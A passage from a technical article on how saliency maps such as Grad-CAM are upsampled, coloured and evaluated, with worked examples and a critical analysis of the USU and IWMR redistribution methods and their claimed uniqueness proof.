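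The overlay function in TorchCAM, another PyTorch package, enlarges the map with a bicubic kernel and squares every value before colouring it (Fernandez, *Source code for torchcam.utils*). TorchCAM's instructions pass the map as a floating-point image, which works. With an 8-bit greyscale image, the squares overflow. The highest value, 255, becomes 65,025, which is stored as 1, its remainder when divided by 256. The most important pixel therefore gets almost the same colour as the lowest value.

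### Colours that look like edges

Jet, the most common rainbow scale, runs from dark blue through turquoise and yellow to dark red, but its brightness doesn't rise steadily with the value. A standard estimate of brightness, which weights red at 21%, green at 72% and blue at 7%, gives these figures for jet.

```
value            0       0.125     0.375      0.64      0.91       1
colour       dark blue    blue   turquoise   yellow     red    dark red
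brightness     0.04       0.07      0.80      0.92      0.19     0.11
```

A bilinear map falls evenly over the 32 pixels between a cell of 1 and a neighbouring cell of 0. But the brightness drops from 0.80 to 0.07 within 8 of those pixels, as the value falls from 0.375 to 0.125. The viewer therefore sees an edge about 24 pixels from the centre of the hot cell, where neither the map nor the grid has one. In a black-and-white print, the most and least important areas are both nearly black.

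A scale that gets steadily darker or lighter avoids these rings. Captum uses white to blue for absolute values. For maps with both signs, it uses red, white and green over a fixed range from −1 to 1, so zero is always white. This is sensible, although red and green are a poor pair for colour-blind readers. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, maps the smallest value to 1 and the largest to 0. If a user then applies jet, the most important area turns dark blue.

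The Grad-CAM example in the Keras documentation colours the coarse grid first and then enlarges the coloured picture, so dark purple appears between a dark red cell and a dark blue one. Dark purple doesn't correspond to any value on the colour scale.

The heatmap's colours change again when it is laid over the photograph. By default, pytorch-grad-cam mixes the heatmap and photograph in equal parts and divides the result by its highest colour value, so the same attribution looks different on snow and on asphalt. Captum's blended heatmap uses a greyscale copy of the photograph, which at least keeps the photograph's colours out of the heatmap.

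### What common tools do by default

The interpolation kernel is often a software default rather than a deliberate choice. According to Captum's documentation, the Grad-CAM paper used bilinear interpolation, but Captum defaults to nearest-neighbour because that also works for data with one or three spatial dimensions. In saliency-metrics' *Utilities*, the same resizing function calls PyTorch for PyTorch tensors and OpenCV for NumPy arrays. PyTorch defaults to nearest-neighbour interpolation and OpenCV to bilinear, so whether the map is stored as a tensor or an array can determine whether the enlarged version looks blocky or smooth.

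| Tool | Kernel | Negative values | Rescaling | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pytorch-grad-cam | Bilinear | Set to zero in the grid | By minimum and maximum, before and after enlarging | Jet |
| Captum | Nearest-neighbour | Kept in the grid, shown as absolute values | After enlarging, with the top 2% of attribution at full strength | White to blue |
| TorchCAM | Bicubic | Set to zero in the grid | None after enlarging, but squares the values | Jet |
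| Keras example | Bicubic, applied to colours | Set to zero in the grid | By the maximum, before enlarging | Jet |

TorchCAM's squaring makes the bicubic ring almost invisible, since even a dip of −0.111 becomes 0.012. It also reduces a cell at half the maximum strength to a quarter of the maximum, so the colours understate moderate importance.

The following example applies the first two tools to a grid in which every row is 8, 0, −6 and each cell is two pixels wide.

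```
pixel                          1      2      3      4      5      6

pytorch-grad-cam
  negatives set to zero        8      8      0      0      0      0
  rescaled                     1      1      0      0      0      0
  enlarged, bilinear           1    0.75   0.25     0      0      0

Captum
  enlarged, nearest            8      8      0      0     -6     -6
  absolute values              8      8      0      0      6      6
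  rescaled                     1      1      0      0    0.75   0.75
```

(The first two pytorch-grad-cam rows repeat each cell's value so that the columns line up.) The right-hand cell has no importance in pytorch-grad-cam's map but is the second most important area in Captum's. The colours make this difference worse, because dark blue marks the least important pixels in pytorch-grad-cam's picture and the most important in Captum's.

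With `relu_attributions=True` and bilinear interpolation, Captum's values match pytorch-grad-cam's in this example, but a small difference remains on larger maps. For an isolated cell that corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels, Captum shows the 24 strongest pixels at full strength because it divides by 0.91 times the cell's value.

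## Measuring what the upsampling did

The errors calculated so far follow from the kernels' formulas. To find out how much they matter in practice, researchers compare enlarged maps with a known answer, or alter the photograph and check whether the model's output changes as the map predicts. Most of these tests were designed to compare attribution methods, and they can give odd results when two maps differ only in the kernel.

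### Shapes whose importance is known

Buono and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on their pictures of squares, triangles and circles. They generated 2,000 grey 224×224-pixel images, each with one shape in the centre, and kept 300 for testing. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and a fully connected network to name the shape, penalising sensitivity to the background as described earlier. They then made coarse grids of 4×4, 7×7 and 14×14 cells and enlarged them with different kernels.

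Overlap in the table is the area shared by the highlighted region and the shape, divided by the area of their union. Concentration is presumably the share of the attribution that falls inside the shape. The pointing game measures how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the shape. The first three columns of scores are for the CNN.

| Kernel | Overlap | Concentration | Pointing game | Overlap, fully connected network |
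|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Bilinear | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Bicubic | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Nearest-neighbour interpolation scores worst on every measure. The order of bicubic and bilinear is less certain. Bicubic has better overlap, while bilinear has better concentration and a better pointing score. However, another table in the same paper lists bicubic at 0.59 for concentration and 0.79 for pointing score, which would put it ahead of bilinear on all three measures.

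Putting every shape in the centre also favours the smooth kernels. The middle cell of a 7×7 grid is centred on the image, so its bilinear spot peaks at the centre of the shape. Suppose the shape is a square 15 pixels wide, apparently the smallest size used, and the grid is perfect, so only the middle cell is above zero. Nearest-neighbour interpolation highlights the whole 32×32 block, and the overlap is 225/1,024 = 0.22. With bilinear interpolation, raising the threshold to 69% of the peak shrinks the spot until it roughly fits the square, and the overlap reaches 0.74.

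If the square moves 8 pixels right and 8 down, it stays inside the same block and none of the 49 values changes. The nearest-neighbour overlap stays at 0.22, but the bilinear map's best overlap at any threshold falls to about 0.2, so its earlier advantage came from the square's position.

Bicubic interpolation gets a similar benefit on the 4×4 and 14×14 grids. In both, four cells meet at the centre of the image, and bicubic interpolation overshoots where four hot cells meet, so its false peak lands on the shape. This layout distorts pointing game scores the most, since a map that always peaked in the middle, regardless of the model, would score 100%.

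Domeniconi and colleagues avoid the problem in the dataset they built to test RefineCAM, their method for sharper maps. This is the set of shapes pasted onto *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They choose each shape's position, size, colour and rotation at random, and include very small shapes to challenge coarse maps. The test pictures use different backgrounds from the training pictures.

Each map's score is its cosine similarity to the true map. This is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two maps, divided by the square root of each map's sum of squares. A score of 1 means the maps have the same pattern, even if their units differ.

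We can work out how this score would treat the kernels for an 8×8-pixel target inside a 32×32 block, where the block's cell has a perfect value and the surrounding cells are zero.

| Position of the target | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the block | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Corner of the block | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average over all positions in the block | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Bilinear interpolation would therefore score better on a benchmark with centred targets, while random positions would make almost no difference between the methods. Domeniconi and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They used the dataset to find out which scores can be trusted when the truth is unknown. They tested ten attribution methods on four networks and checked how well each score agreed with the cosine similarity. Average Drop, on which a map of all ones can get the best score, agreed least.

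### Infidelity mostly measures the size of the numbers

Infidelity treats a saliency map as a set of predictions. If a perturbation subtracts $I(x)$ from pixel $x$ of an image $X$, the map predicts that the model's output $f$ will fall by the sum of $I(x)$ times the attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many perturbations:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_x I(x)\,\tilde A(x) - \big(f(X)-f(X-I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

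If the map predicts that the output will fall by 3 and it falls by 2, the squared error is 1. Multiplying the map by 100 raises the predicted fall to 300 and the squared error to 298² = 88,804, although the heatmap looks the same.

Buono and colleagues enlarged VGG16's Grad-CAM maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and obtained the following scores. Pixel flipping and ROAD, explained below, measure how the model's output changes as pixels are removed. Lower scores are better in all three columns.

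| Kernel | Infidelity (millions) | Pixel flipping | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.15 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Bilinear | 6.91 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Bicubic | 7.82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Lanczos-3 | 8.14 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The worst kernel's infidelity is 18% higher than the best kernel's. The kernels rank in the same order for all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, with a spread of 14–19%, so the order is probably not due to chance. However, the significance tests compared only the paper's own method with bilinear interpolation, not the kernels with each other.

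The size of the errors is more informative than their spread. The square root of 6.91 million is about 2,600, so the predictions typically missed by thousands of units. A probability can't change by more than 1, and class scores before conversion to probabilities are larger but nowhere near thousands. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, gives a score of 23.7 for a gazelle that VGG-16 recognised. Nearly all of the error must therefore come from the map's side of the subtraction. This is plausible, because a map with an average value of only 0.1 sums to about 5,000 over 50,176 pixels.

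A blank map predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. Even if every perturbation reduced a score of 23.7 to zero, the blank map's infidelity would be 562. Lower is better, and this would be more than 10,000 times lower than the infidelity of any of the four kernels. It would also be far lower than the 0.11 million that Buono and colleagues report for their mass-conserving method.

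The 18% spread is therefore weak evidence of where the kernels put the importance. When the map's term dominates, infidelity grows with the square of the map's values, so multiplying every value of the bilinear map by 1.085 (about √1.18) would worsen the score as much as switching to Lanczos-3. The kernels also start from the same 49 values and shift importance by a few dozen pixels at most. If a perturbation covers an area much wider than a cell, all four kernels put nearly the same total inside it, and infidelity misses most of the leakage.

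In Buono and colleagues' table, nearest-neighbour interpolation has higher infidelity than bilinear interpolation. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that interpolation has high infidelity because mass leaks across block boundaries, since bilinear interpolation leaks mass and nearest-neighbour interpolation does not.

The units of infidelity are a problem even within the paper. For bilinear Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet, the average over the three networks is 1,384 in one table, while the values in another table average 92 million. Comparing infidelity only between maps in the same table is safest.

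A simple repair is to give each map the multiplier that suits it best before calculating the error. Write $a$ for the change that the map predicts and $b$ for the change that occurs. The best multiplier is $\mathbb{E}[ab]/\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, and the infidelity that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]^2}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}$$

This score doesn't change when the map's values are all doubled or halved. A blank map gets $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, the worst possible score, so any map that predicts something useful will beat it.

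### Scores that use only the order of the pixels

Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in order of importance and plots the model's confidence as they disappear. The score is the area under the curve, so a low score means the pixels removed first mattered. Insertion starts with a blurred photograph and restores the pixels in the same order, and a high score is better. Pixel flipping is essentially the same test as Deletion. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses steps of 1%, or 502 pixels, for 224×224 images.

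Removing pixels one by one can confuse a network for reasons that have nothing to do with their importance. Grabska-Barwińska points out that it creates fine, high-contrast patterns, which tend to ruin the network's performance wherever they are. ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, reduces this problem by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues calculate it by removing pixels in both orders:

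$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(f(X_{\text{least},k}) - f(X_{\text{most},k})\Big)$$

$X_{\text{least},k}$ is the image without the least important fraction $k$ of its pixels, $X_{\text{most},k}$ is the image without the most important fraction, and $K$ contains 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A high score is good here, but a low score is good in the tables of Buono and colleagues and of Danese and colleagues, apparently because they remove only the most important pixels.

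All of these scores depend on the ranking of the pixels, not their values. Domeniconi and colleagues demonstrate this by raising every value in a map to the power of 1/8. A pixel at 0.1 rises to 0.75 and one at 0.01 to 0.56, so most of the heatmap turns to warm colors, but the ROAD score stays at 0.71. They propose ARCC, which combines ROAD with two scores that depend on the values. One is higher for maps that highlight less of the image. The other measures how similar the map is to the one the method produces for the image masked by the first map. The same change to the values lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

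For the same reason, ranking hides much of the leakage from a bilinear kernel. Suppose the true importance fills one block of 1,024 pixels and a bilinear map spreads it into a spot. Of the 1,024 highest pixels in that spot, 88% lie inside the block. Deletion therefore measures an error of 12%, although 44% of the mass has left the block. ROAD with the fractions above is even less sensitive. Its smallest step removes 20% of the image, the area of almost ten blocks, so it can barely detect a change at the edge of one.

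Nearest-neighbour maps have a different problem. All 1,024 pixels in a block have the same value, so when a step of 502 pixels removes about half of them, the map doesn't determine which half. Software that sorts ties in reading order deletes the top of the block, while software that breaks ties at random deletes pixels scattered across it. The network may respond quite differently to these two deletions, so the same map can get different scores depending on how the software breaks ties.

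Given all this, we would expect small differences between kernels on these tests. But the results of Buono and colleagues follow a strange pattern. In all nine combinations of dataset and network, bicubic interpolation is exactly 0.01 worse than bilinear on both pixel flipping and ROAD, and nearest-neighbour and Lanczos-3 are exactly 0.02 worse. Nearest-neighbour and Lanczos-3 also tie on all five scores other than infidelity in every combination, for 45 ties out of 45. One of those scores measures how concentrated the map is, and the flat squares produced by nearest-neighbour should rarely match the rings produced by Lanczos-3 to two decimals. Until someone reproduces these numbers, they are weak evidence for any kernel.

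### Good ranking with almost no mass on the target

Danese and colleagues tested saliency maps on photographs of industrial products with outlined defects, taken from the VisA dataset. RISE, which averages random masks, scored very well on one measure and very badly on another.

The first measure was AUROC, the probability that a random pixel of the defect has a higher value than a random pixel from the area around it. RISE scored 0.923, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The second measure was the share of the map's positive mass inside a box around the defect. That share was 0.021 for RISE and 0.019 for a random map. On Real-IAD, a second collection of product photographs, RISE had an AUROC of 0.959 and a mass share of 0.031, compared with a share of 0.029 for a random map.

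These results are compatible. A random map's share is simply the fraction of the image that the box covers, so the average box covers about 1.9%. If every pixel in the box had a value of 1.11 and every other pixel had 1.00, the ranking would be perfect and the mass share would be

$$\frac{0.019 \times 1.11}{0.019 \times 1.11 + 0.981 \times 1.00} = 0.021$$

RISE tends to produce maps like this because irrelevant cells get some of the credit for relevant ones, which gives the whole map a high baseline. The baseline is higher still if the model's score stays well above zero when the defect is hidden. Danese and colleagues note that the mass share depends on where a method sets its zero. When they kept only the top 0.1% of pixels and set the rest to zero, RISE's share on VisA rose from 0.021 to 0.585, which is consistent with a high baseline.

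AUROC compares the defect only with its surroundings, while the mass share includes the whole photograph, so noise far from the defect affects only the mass share.

Upsampling contributes, but it can't be the main cause. RISE enlarges its masks bilinearly and shifts them at random, so a single point of evidence appears as one bilinear spot blurred by another. This is the cubic B-spline discussed earlier, which keeps 36% of its mass in a central area the size of one cell. Each of the 49 cells covers 2% of the image, about the same as the average defect box. Without a floor, a well-placed spot would therefore leave about a third of its mass in the box rather than a fiftieth.

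Subtracting the floor would be a better first step than changing the kernel. Someone who saw only the mass share might conclude that RISE had missed the defects and blame its coarse masks.

### Saving a map at a lower resolution

A benchmark can also upsample maps even when it isn't designed to test upsampling. Danese and colleagues used photographs up to 8,192 pixels wide but stored the maps for some methods at only 256 to 330 pixels, so they had to enlarge those maps again to score them. To check whether this mattered, they compared stored maps with full-size ones for two methods.

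| Images | Change for Occlusion | Change for RISE |
|---|---|---|
| VisA | within ±0.001 | −0.018 |
| Crops of lymph-node slides | within ±0.001 | +0.006 |
| Real-IAD | not reported | +0.16 |

The score is a version of Deletion that starts by deleting 1/262,144 of the image and increases the fraction in logarithmic steps, because a first step of 1% could remove a small defect entirely. Lower scores are better. On Real-IAD at full size, RISE averaged 0.793 and a random map averaged 0.927. If the change of 0.16 applied to every RISE map, storage alone would make RISE look worse than random. Danese and colleagues left the affected scores out of their results.

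The first steps of the test probably explain part of this. In the largest Real-IAD image, 2,992 pixels wide, the first step removes 34 pixels. One pixel of a stored map covers 82 to 137 pixels of that image, so the map can't determine which 34 to remove first. In a smooth map like RISE's, small changes near the peak can completely alter that order. Occlusion, which hides one large square at a time, produces broad flat areas that shrinking barely changes.

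Image size can't be the whole explanation, because the slide crops were even larger and RISE's score on them hardly changed. RISE located the tumours in those crops poorly, with an AUROC of 0.620, so its ranking may have contained little information for storage to destroy.

For a method that starts from a coarse grid, an easy remedy is to save the grid and the name of the interpolation kernel instead of the upsampled map.

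### What replaces the hidden pixels

How a test hides pixels can matter more than the interpolation kernel. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran Deletion, where lower scores are better, on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. When they painted the patches black, HiResCAM scored 0.358, slightly worse than the 0.355 for removing patches in random order. When they instead excluded the patches from the transformer's attention, the step in which patches exchange information, HiResCAM scored 0.417 and the random order 0.512, so the same maps were clearly better than chance.

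They suspect that the black patches were so unlike anything in the scans that the network failed no matter which part of a scan they covered. For comparison, the four kernels differed by only 0.02 on pixel flipping. A study that changes both the kernel and the replacement could easily mistake the replacement's effect for the kernel's.

Poolpol and colleagues also avoid most of the upsampling problem. They reduce each map to one score per patch and delete whole patches, so the test never depends on how values vary inside a patch.

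Grabska-Barwińska offers a useful control for the damage that hiding does by itself. Her test removes pixels until the network changes its decision, and records how much of the image had to go:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and $x_s$ is the image when the decision changes. If half of the pixels in a uniformly bright image have been removed, $e$ is $1 - \sqrt{0.5} = 0.29$. The test then repeats the removal with saliency maps that the same method made for other photographs, and subtracts the result. These maps have the same typical blobs, rings or block edges but highlight the wrong places, so a kernel's score doesn't improve from damage caused only by the shape of the removed region. A random map of single pixels doesn't control for the effect of shape.

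### A check for your own maps

The following procedure separates what the interpolation kernel changed from what the attribution method produced. It requires a copy of the coarse grid saved before any rescaling.

1. Enlarge the grid with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, using the same placement for all three. Don't rescale or clip the results.
2. Average each enlarged map over the blocks, which gives three new grids of the original size. The nearest-neighbour one should equal the original exactly. If it doesn't, the blocks and the cells are out of line, and that needs fixing first.
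3. For the other two, add up the absolute differences from the original grid and divide by the sum of the original absolute values. Report this percentage, and check whether any cells have changed places in the ranking.
4. Note the highest and lowest value of each enlarged map. Values outside the range of the grid come from the kernel.

The row 10, 5, 10, 6, 0, the earlier example of leakage reversing a ranking, gives these results if the rows above and below are identical to it. The bicubic kernel has $a = -0.75$.

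```
cell                  1       2       3       4       5     change

coarse grid        10.00    5.00   10.00    6.00    0.00
nearest-neighbour  10.00    5.00   10.00    6.00    0.00      0%
bilinear            9.38    6.25    8.88    5.75    0.75     13%
bicubic             9.53    5.82    9.35    5.95    0.37      8%
```

With bilinear interpolation, the percentage ranges from 0 for a flat map to a maximum of 88% for an isolated cell away from the edges. In this row it is only 13%, but the second and fourth cells have swapped ranks. With bicubic interpolation, they narrowly keep their order. The fourth step is necessary because bicubic dips and peaks within a block can cancel in the average.

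The remaining steps bring in the model.

5. Hide whole blocks of the photograph, starting with the highest cell of the coarse grid, and record the class score after each. A 7×7 grid needs 50 runs of the model, including one for the intact photograph. Since the order comes from the grid, no kernel is involved.
6. If a kernel changed the ranking of two blocks, hide each of them alone. In the example, suppose that hiding the fourth block lowers the score more than hiding the second. The coarse grid had the order right and the bilinear map reversed it.
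7. Repeat with a second kind of replacement, for instance a blurred copy of the block instead of its average colour. For a transformer, exclude the patches from attention if the software allows it.
8. Repeat the fifth step with the grids of a few dozen other photographs. If their curves fall as fast as the real one, the score is responding to the holes.

For a PyTorch ResNet-50, the corrected cell positions are 32 pixels apart, starting from pixel 0. If the hidden squares aren't centred on these positions, the test hides the wrong part of the photograph.

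Hiding blocks one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice in the photograph. If either of two identical marks is enough for the model, hiding one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Danese and colleagues tested four methods based on hiding parts of the image, using artificial scenes with two or four copies of a target. The methods found only 29–70% of the copies. When two similar objects both have high values in the grid but hiding either one alone has little effect, the map may still be right, and hiding both together can test this.

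## Redistributing each cell's mass within its own block

Interpolation kernels use only distances, so they can't use the photograph or the model to decide where in a block the importance belongs. Buono and colleagues propose a replacement that can, called Universal Semantic-Aware Upsampling (USU). It keeps each cell's mass inside its own block and uses new runs of the model to choose which pixels there receive most of it.

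Mapmakers do something similar with census data. Given a district's population and a land-use map, they can assign all the residents to housing areas rather than spread them over lakes as well. The district's total stays correct, and the extra detail comes from the land-use map. In USU, it comes from hiding parts of the photograph.

### How USU divides a block

A segmentation algorithm first outlines regions of the photograph. USU then masks segments, fills the gaps, runs the model on the altered pictures, and gives each segment a score between 0 and 1 for its importance. Write $s(x)$ for the score of the segment that contains pixel $x$, $N$ for the set of pixels in the block, and $M$ for the block's mass. The displayed value is

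$$\tilde A(x) = M\,\frac{e^{s(x)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{y\in N} e^{s(y)/\varepsilon}}$$

The paper first subtracts 0.5 from every score, which doesn't change the result because the extra factor cancels. The temperature $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly the scores affect the redistribution.

Suppose a quarter of a block's pixels belong to a segment with a score of 0.8, and the rest belong to one with a score of 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each pixel in the quarter gets $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148 times as much as a pixel outside it. The quarter's share of the mass is

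$$\frac{0.25 \times 148.4}{0.25 \times 148.4 + 0.75} = 0.98$$

The table gives the results for other temperatures, if the cell has a value of 1.

```
temperature    mass in the quarter    value there    value elsewhere

    0.1               98%                3.92             0.03
    0.2               80%                3.21             0.26
    0.5               48%                1.90             0.70
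    1                 35%                1.42             0.86
```

As the temperature rises further, the quarter's share approaches 25% and the block becomes flat. Nearest-neighbour interpolation is therefore the limiting case of USU in which the scores have no influence.

A low temperature helps when the scores are right. If the model used exactly this quarter of the block, USU at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ misplaces only 2% of the mass, compared with 75% for a flat block. But if the model used a different quarter, USU misplaces 99%, which is worse than the flat block.

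Small errors in the scores also matter. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a score difference of 0.1 between the two segments raises the quarter's share from 25% to 48%. Hiding segments can easily produce errors of that size, since the result depends on what replaces the hidden segment. Hiding one segment at a time also underrates evidence that appears twice, just as hiding one block at a time does.

The formula also works only if the cell's mass is non-negative. If the cell's value is −1, the segment that scored 0.8 receives 98% of the negative mass, so the region that most supports the class appears as the strongest evidence against it. Grad-CAM avoids this by setting negative cells to zero, but the problem remains for maps that keep their negative values.

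### Jumps at block edges

USU redistributes the mass in each block separately, so a segment can change brightness where it crosses a block boundary. If two neighbouring cells both have the value 1, and a segment with a score of 0.8 covers a quarter of the first block and all of the second, the segment's pixels get 3.92 in the first block and 1 in the second. If a third cell has the same value but its block contains only background, every pixel there gets 1, the same as the important segment's pixels in the second block.

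The effect is strongest where an important segment barely enters a block. If 10 of the 1,024 pixels have a score of 0.8 and the rest have 0.3, those ten receive 59% of the mass, so each gets about 61 times the cell's value. Rescaling the map by its maximum would then leave a few very bright pixels and dim nearly everything else. These bright slivers follow real outlines in the photograph and could pass for precise evidence, whereas a nearest-neighbour map has obvious block edges.

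Keeping each cell's mass within its block also assumes that the block is in the right place. With the uncorrected ResNet-50 placement described earlier, USU would distribute the mass within a block that is 15.5 pixels too far right and down.

### Choosing the size of the segments

Large segments can combine important and unimportant regions, while small ones split up objects. Buono and colleagues therefore start with large segments and divide them further only where the scores change. They find these places by multiplying the 3×3 scores around each pixel by the following numbers and adding up the results.

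```
-1    0    1
 0    0    0
 1    0   -1
```

If all nine scores are equal, the sum is zero. If the sum's absolute value exceeds a threshold anywhere in a segment, the software divides that segment and scores the new pieces. It then blends the old and new scores at each pixel, giving the new ones more weight where the sum is large. The process stops when the scores settle or after a maximum number of rounds.

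The paper's supplement describes the sum as registering changes at segment boundaries, but the sum misses straight vertical and horizontal ones. Suppose the score is 0.9 to the left of a vertical boundary and 0.1 to the right. The top row contributes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and the bottom row contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the sum is zero. The test detects corners and slanted boundaries, so a rectangular sign would still qualify for division. Along its straight sides, however, the blend would give more weight to the old scores, as it does where scores are uniform.

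The outlines still come from the segmentation algorithm, as in LIME. The model's scores determine which segments to divide, but they can't add an outline that the algorithm doesn't produce.

### The four requirements

Buono and colleagues justify the formula with four requirements for upsampling.

1. Conservation: the pixel values in a block add up to the block's mass.
2. Monotonicity: in a block with non-negative mass, a pixel with a higher segment score never gets a lower value than a pixel with a lower score.
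3. Constant conditioning strength: raising a score by a given amount multiplies the pixel's weight by the same factor, whatever the score was before.
4. Locality: a pixel's value depends only on the mass and the scores in its own block.

They prove that kernels reaching across block boundaries violate conservation, monotonicity and locality. To show that conservation fails, they use a map that is zero everywhere except at one point just outside a block. The block's true mass is zero, but a kernel that reaches across the boundary gives some of the block's pixels nonzero values, which is the leakage calculated earlier.

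The same map shows that locality fails. Also setting the outside point to zero changes the displayed values inside the block, even though the underlying values there stay the same.

For monotonicity, they choose two pixels in the same block that belong to different segments and have different displayed values. A kernel does not depend on the scores, so they can violate monotonicity by giving the pixel with the lower value the higher score, which leaves the map unchanged.

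These proofs are sound for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation, but they don't apply to nearest-neighbour interpolation, which never crosses a block boundary. Nearest-neighbour interpolation conserves mass and is local. It also satisfies monotonicity as the proofs use it, because all pixels in a block get the same value, so a higher-scoring pixel never gets less than a lower-scoring one. It trivially has constant conditioning strength too, since raising a score always multiplies the weight by 1. The paper's table of which methods meet the requirements leaves it out.

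Monotonicity would exclude it only if higher scores had to receive strictly higher values. The uniqueness proof does assume this, but this strict version already requires upsampling to use segment scores, which no fixed kernel does.

### Does the formula follow from the requirements?

Buono and colleagues claim that their formula is the only one that meets all four requirements, apart from the choice of temperature. To argue this, they assume that doubling a block's mass doubles every value in it, so each pixel has a weight that doesn't depend on the mass.

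1. From locality, they infer that the ratio of two pixels' weights depends only on the scores of those two pixels.
2. Ratios must be consistent with each other. If one pixel gets twice as much as another, and that one gets three times as much as a third, the first gets six times as much as the third. Each score $s$ must therefore have a fixed number $\varphi(s)$ to which the weight is proportional, and monotonicity makes $\varphi$ increase with the score.
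3. Conservation requires the weights to add up to 1, so each weight is $\varphi(s)$ divided by the sum of $\varphi$ over the block.
4. Constant conditioning strength requires $\varphi(s+\Delta)/\varphi(s)$ to depend only on $\Delta$. The logarithm of $\varphi$ must then be a straight line, which makes $\varphi$ an exponential.

The last step rules out $\varphi(s) = s^2$, for example, because raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 would quadruple the weight, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would multiply it by only 1.27.

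The first step is wrong. Locality prevents other blocks from affecting a pixel, but a third segment in the same block can still affect the ratio between two others.

Weights based on rank are a simple counterexample. The pixels with the lowest score in the block get a weight of 1, those with the next-lowest score get a weight of 2, and so on. Each pixel's share of the cell's mass is its weight divided by the block's total weight. This method conserves mass, favours higher scores and uses nothing outside the block. In a block with only the scores 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio of their weights is 2. If the block also has pixels with a score of 0.5, the ratio becomes 3, whereas a fixed $\varphi$ would give the same ratio in both cases.

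Requiring weights to change smoothly would rule out ranks, which jump when two scores change places, but it would not rule out another well-known counterexample, sparsemax. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced it as an alternative to softmax, the machine-learning name for the exponential formula. Unlike softmax, sparsemax can give some options a weight of exactly zero. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) explains that it subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is set so that the weights add up to 1.

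```
scores in the block     threshold     weights               ratio of 0.8 to 0.2

0.8        0.2            0.00        0.80         0.20              4
0.8  0.5   0.2            0.17        0.63  0.33   0.03             19
```

Requiring every weight to be positive would exclude sparsemax, but the proof would still fail. One counterexample keeps the exponential formula but sets each block's temperature to 0.1 plus the difference between the block's highest and lowest scores. For a block with scores 0.8 and 0.5, the temperature is 0.4 and the ratio of the weights is $e^{0.3/0.4} = 2.1$. Adding a pixel with a score of 0.1 raises the temperature to 0.8 and lowers that ratio to 1.5. The weights are positive and change smoothly, and within each block, higher scores get larger weights and equal score differences give equal weight ratios.

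The proof must therefore also assume that ratios don't depend on the other scores in the block. Buono and colleagues borrow this assumption from choice theory, where it is an axiom. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the original theorem, which Luce published in 1959 for the probabilities of choosing options from a menu. Luce derived the ratio form by assuming that these probabilities are positive and that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu.

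Adding this assumption would repair the proof, but it makes the result much less surprising, because the assumption already contains most of the formula.

The choice of an exponential also depends on the scale of the scores. The supplement rejects $\varphi(s) = (s/(1-s))^\gamma$ because it treats equal gaps in $s$ unequally. But if $s$ is a probability, the same formula becomes the exponential $e^{\gamma z}$ when written in terms of the log-odds $z = \ln(s/(1-s))$. Someone who scored segments in log-odds would therefore reach the rejected formula from the same requirements.

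### The variant that moves mass between blocks

Strictly conserving each block's mass preserves mistakes in the coarse grid. If Grad-CAM wrongly gives a cell zero, that cell's block stays empty however high its segments score. Buono and colleagues therefore offer a variant, importance-weighted mass redistribution (IWMR), which conserves the total mass of the map but not the mass of each block.

Write $\lambda_k$ for the highest segment score found in block $k$, $n_k$ for the number of pixels in the block, and $\varepsilon_\Lambda$ for a second temperature. The block's new mass is

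$$\tilde M_k = M_{\text{total}}\,\frac{n_k\,e^{\lambda_k/\varepsilon_\Lambda}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{\lambda_j/\varepsilon_\Lambda}}$$

IWMR then divides this mass within the block exactly as USU does.

The formula doesn't include the block's original mass, $M_k$. It uses only the coarse grid's total mass, so how that mass was distributed among the blocks has no effect on the result. If two blocks of equal size have masses of 9 and 1 and the same highest score, IWMR gives each a mass of 5. The paper says that equal importances leave the masses unchanged and reduce IWMR to USU, but this is true only if the masses were already equal.

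For the same reason, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce the same heatmap for a photograph after rescaling, provided both grids have a positive total. The result is a map of the segment scores, somewhat distorted by the blocks, and it no longer contains any information about the method that produced the grid.

Replacing $n_k$ with $M_k$ in the formula would fix this. Equal scores would then leave the masses at 9 and 1, and unequal scores would shift mass towards the higher-scoring block. But a cell with zero mass would stay at zero, so this version couldn't fill the empty blocks either.

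The software may not follow the printed formula, which discards the original masses and so should change them far more than bilinear interpolation does. Buono and colleagues report that IWMR changed the block masses by only 0.00038 on average, compared with 0.123 for bilinear interpolation.

### Results on shapes and photographs

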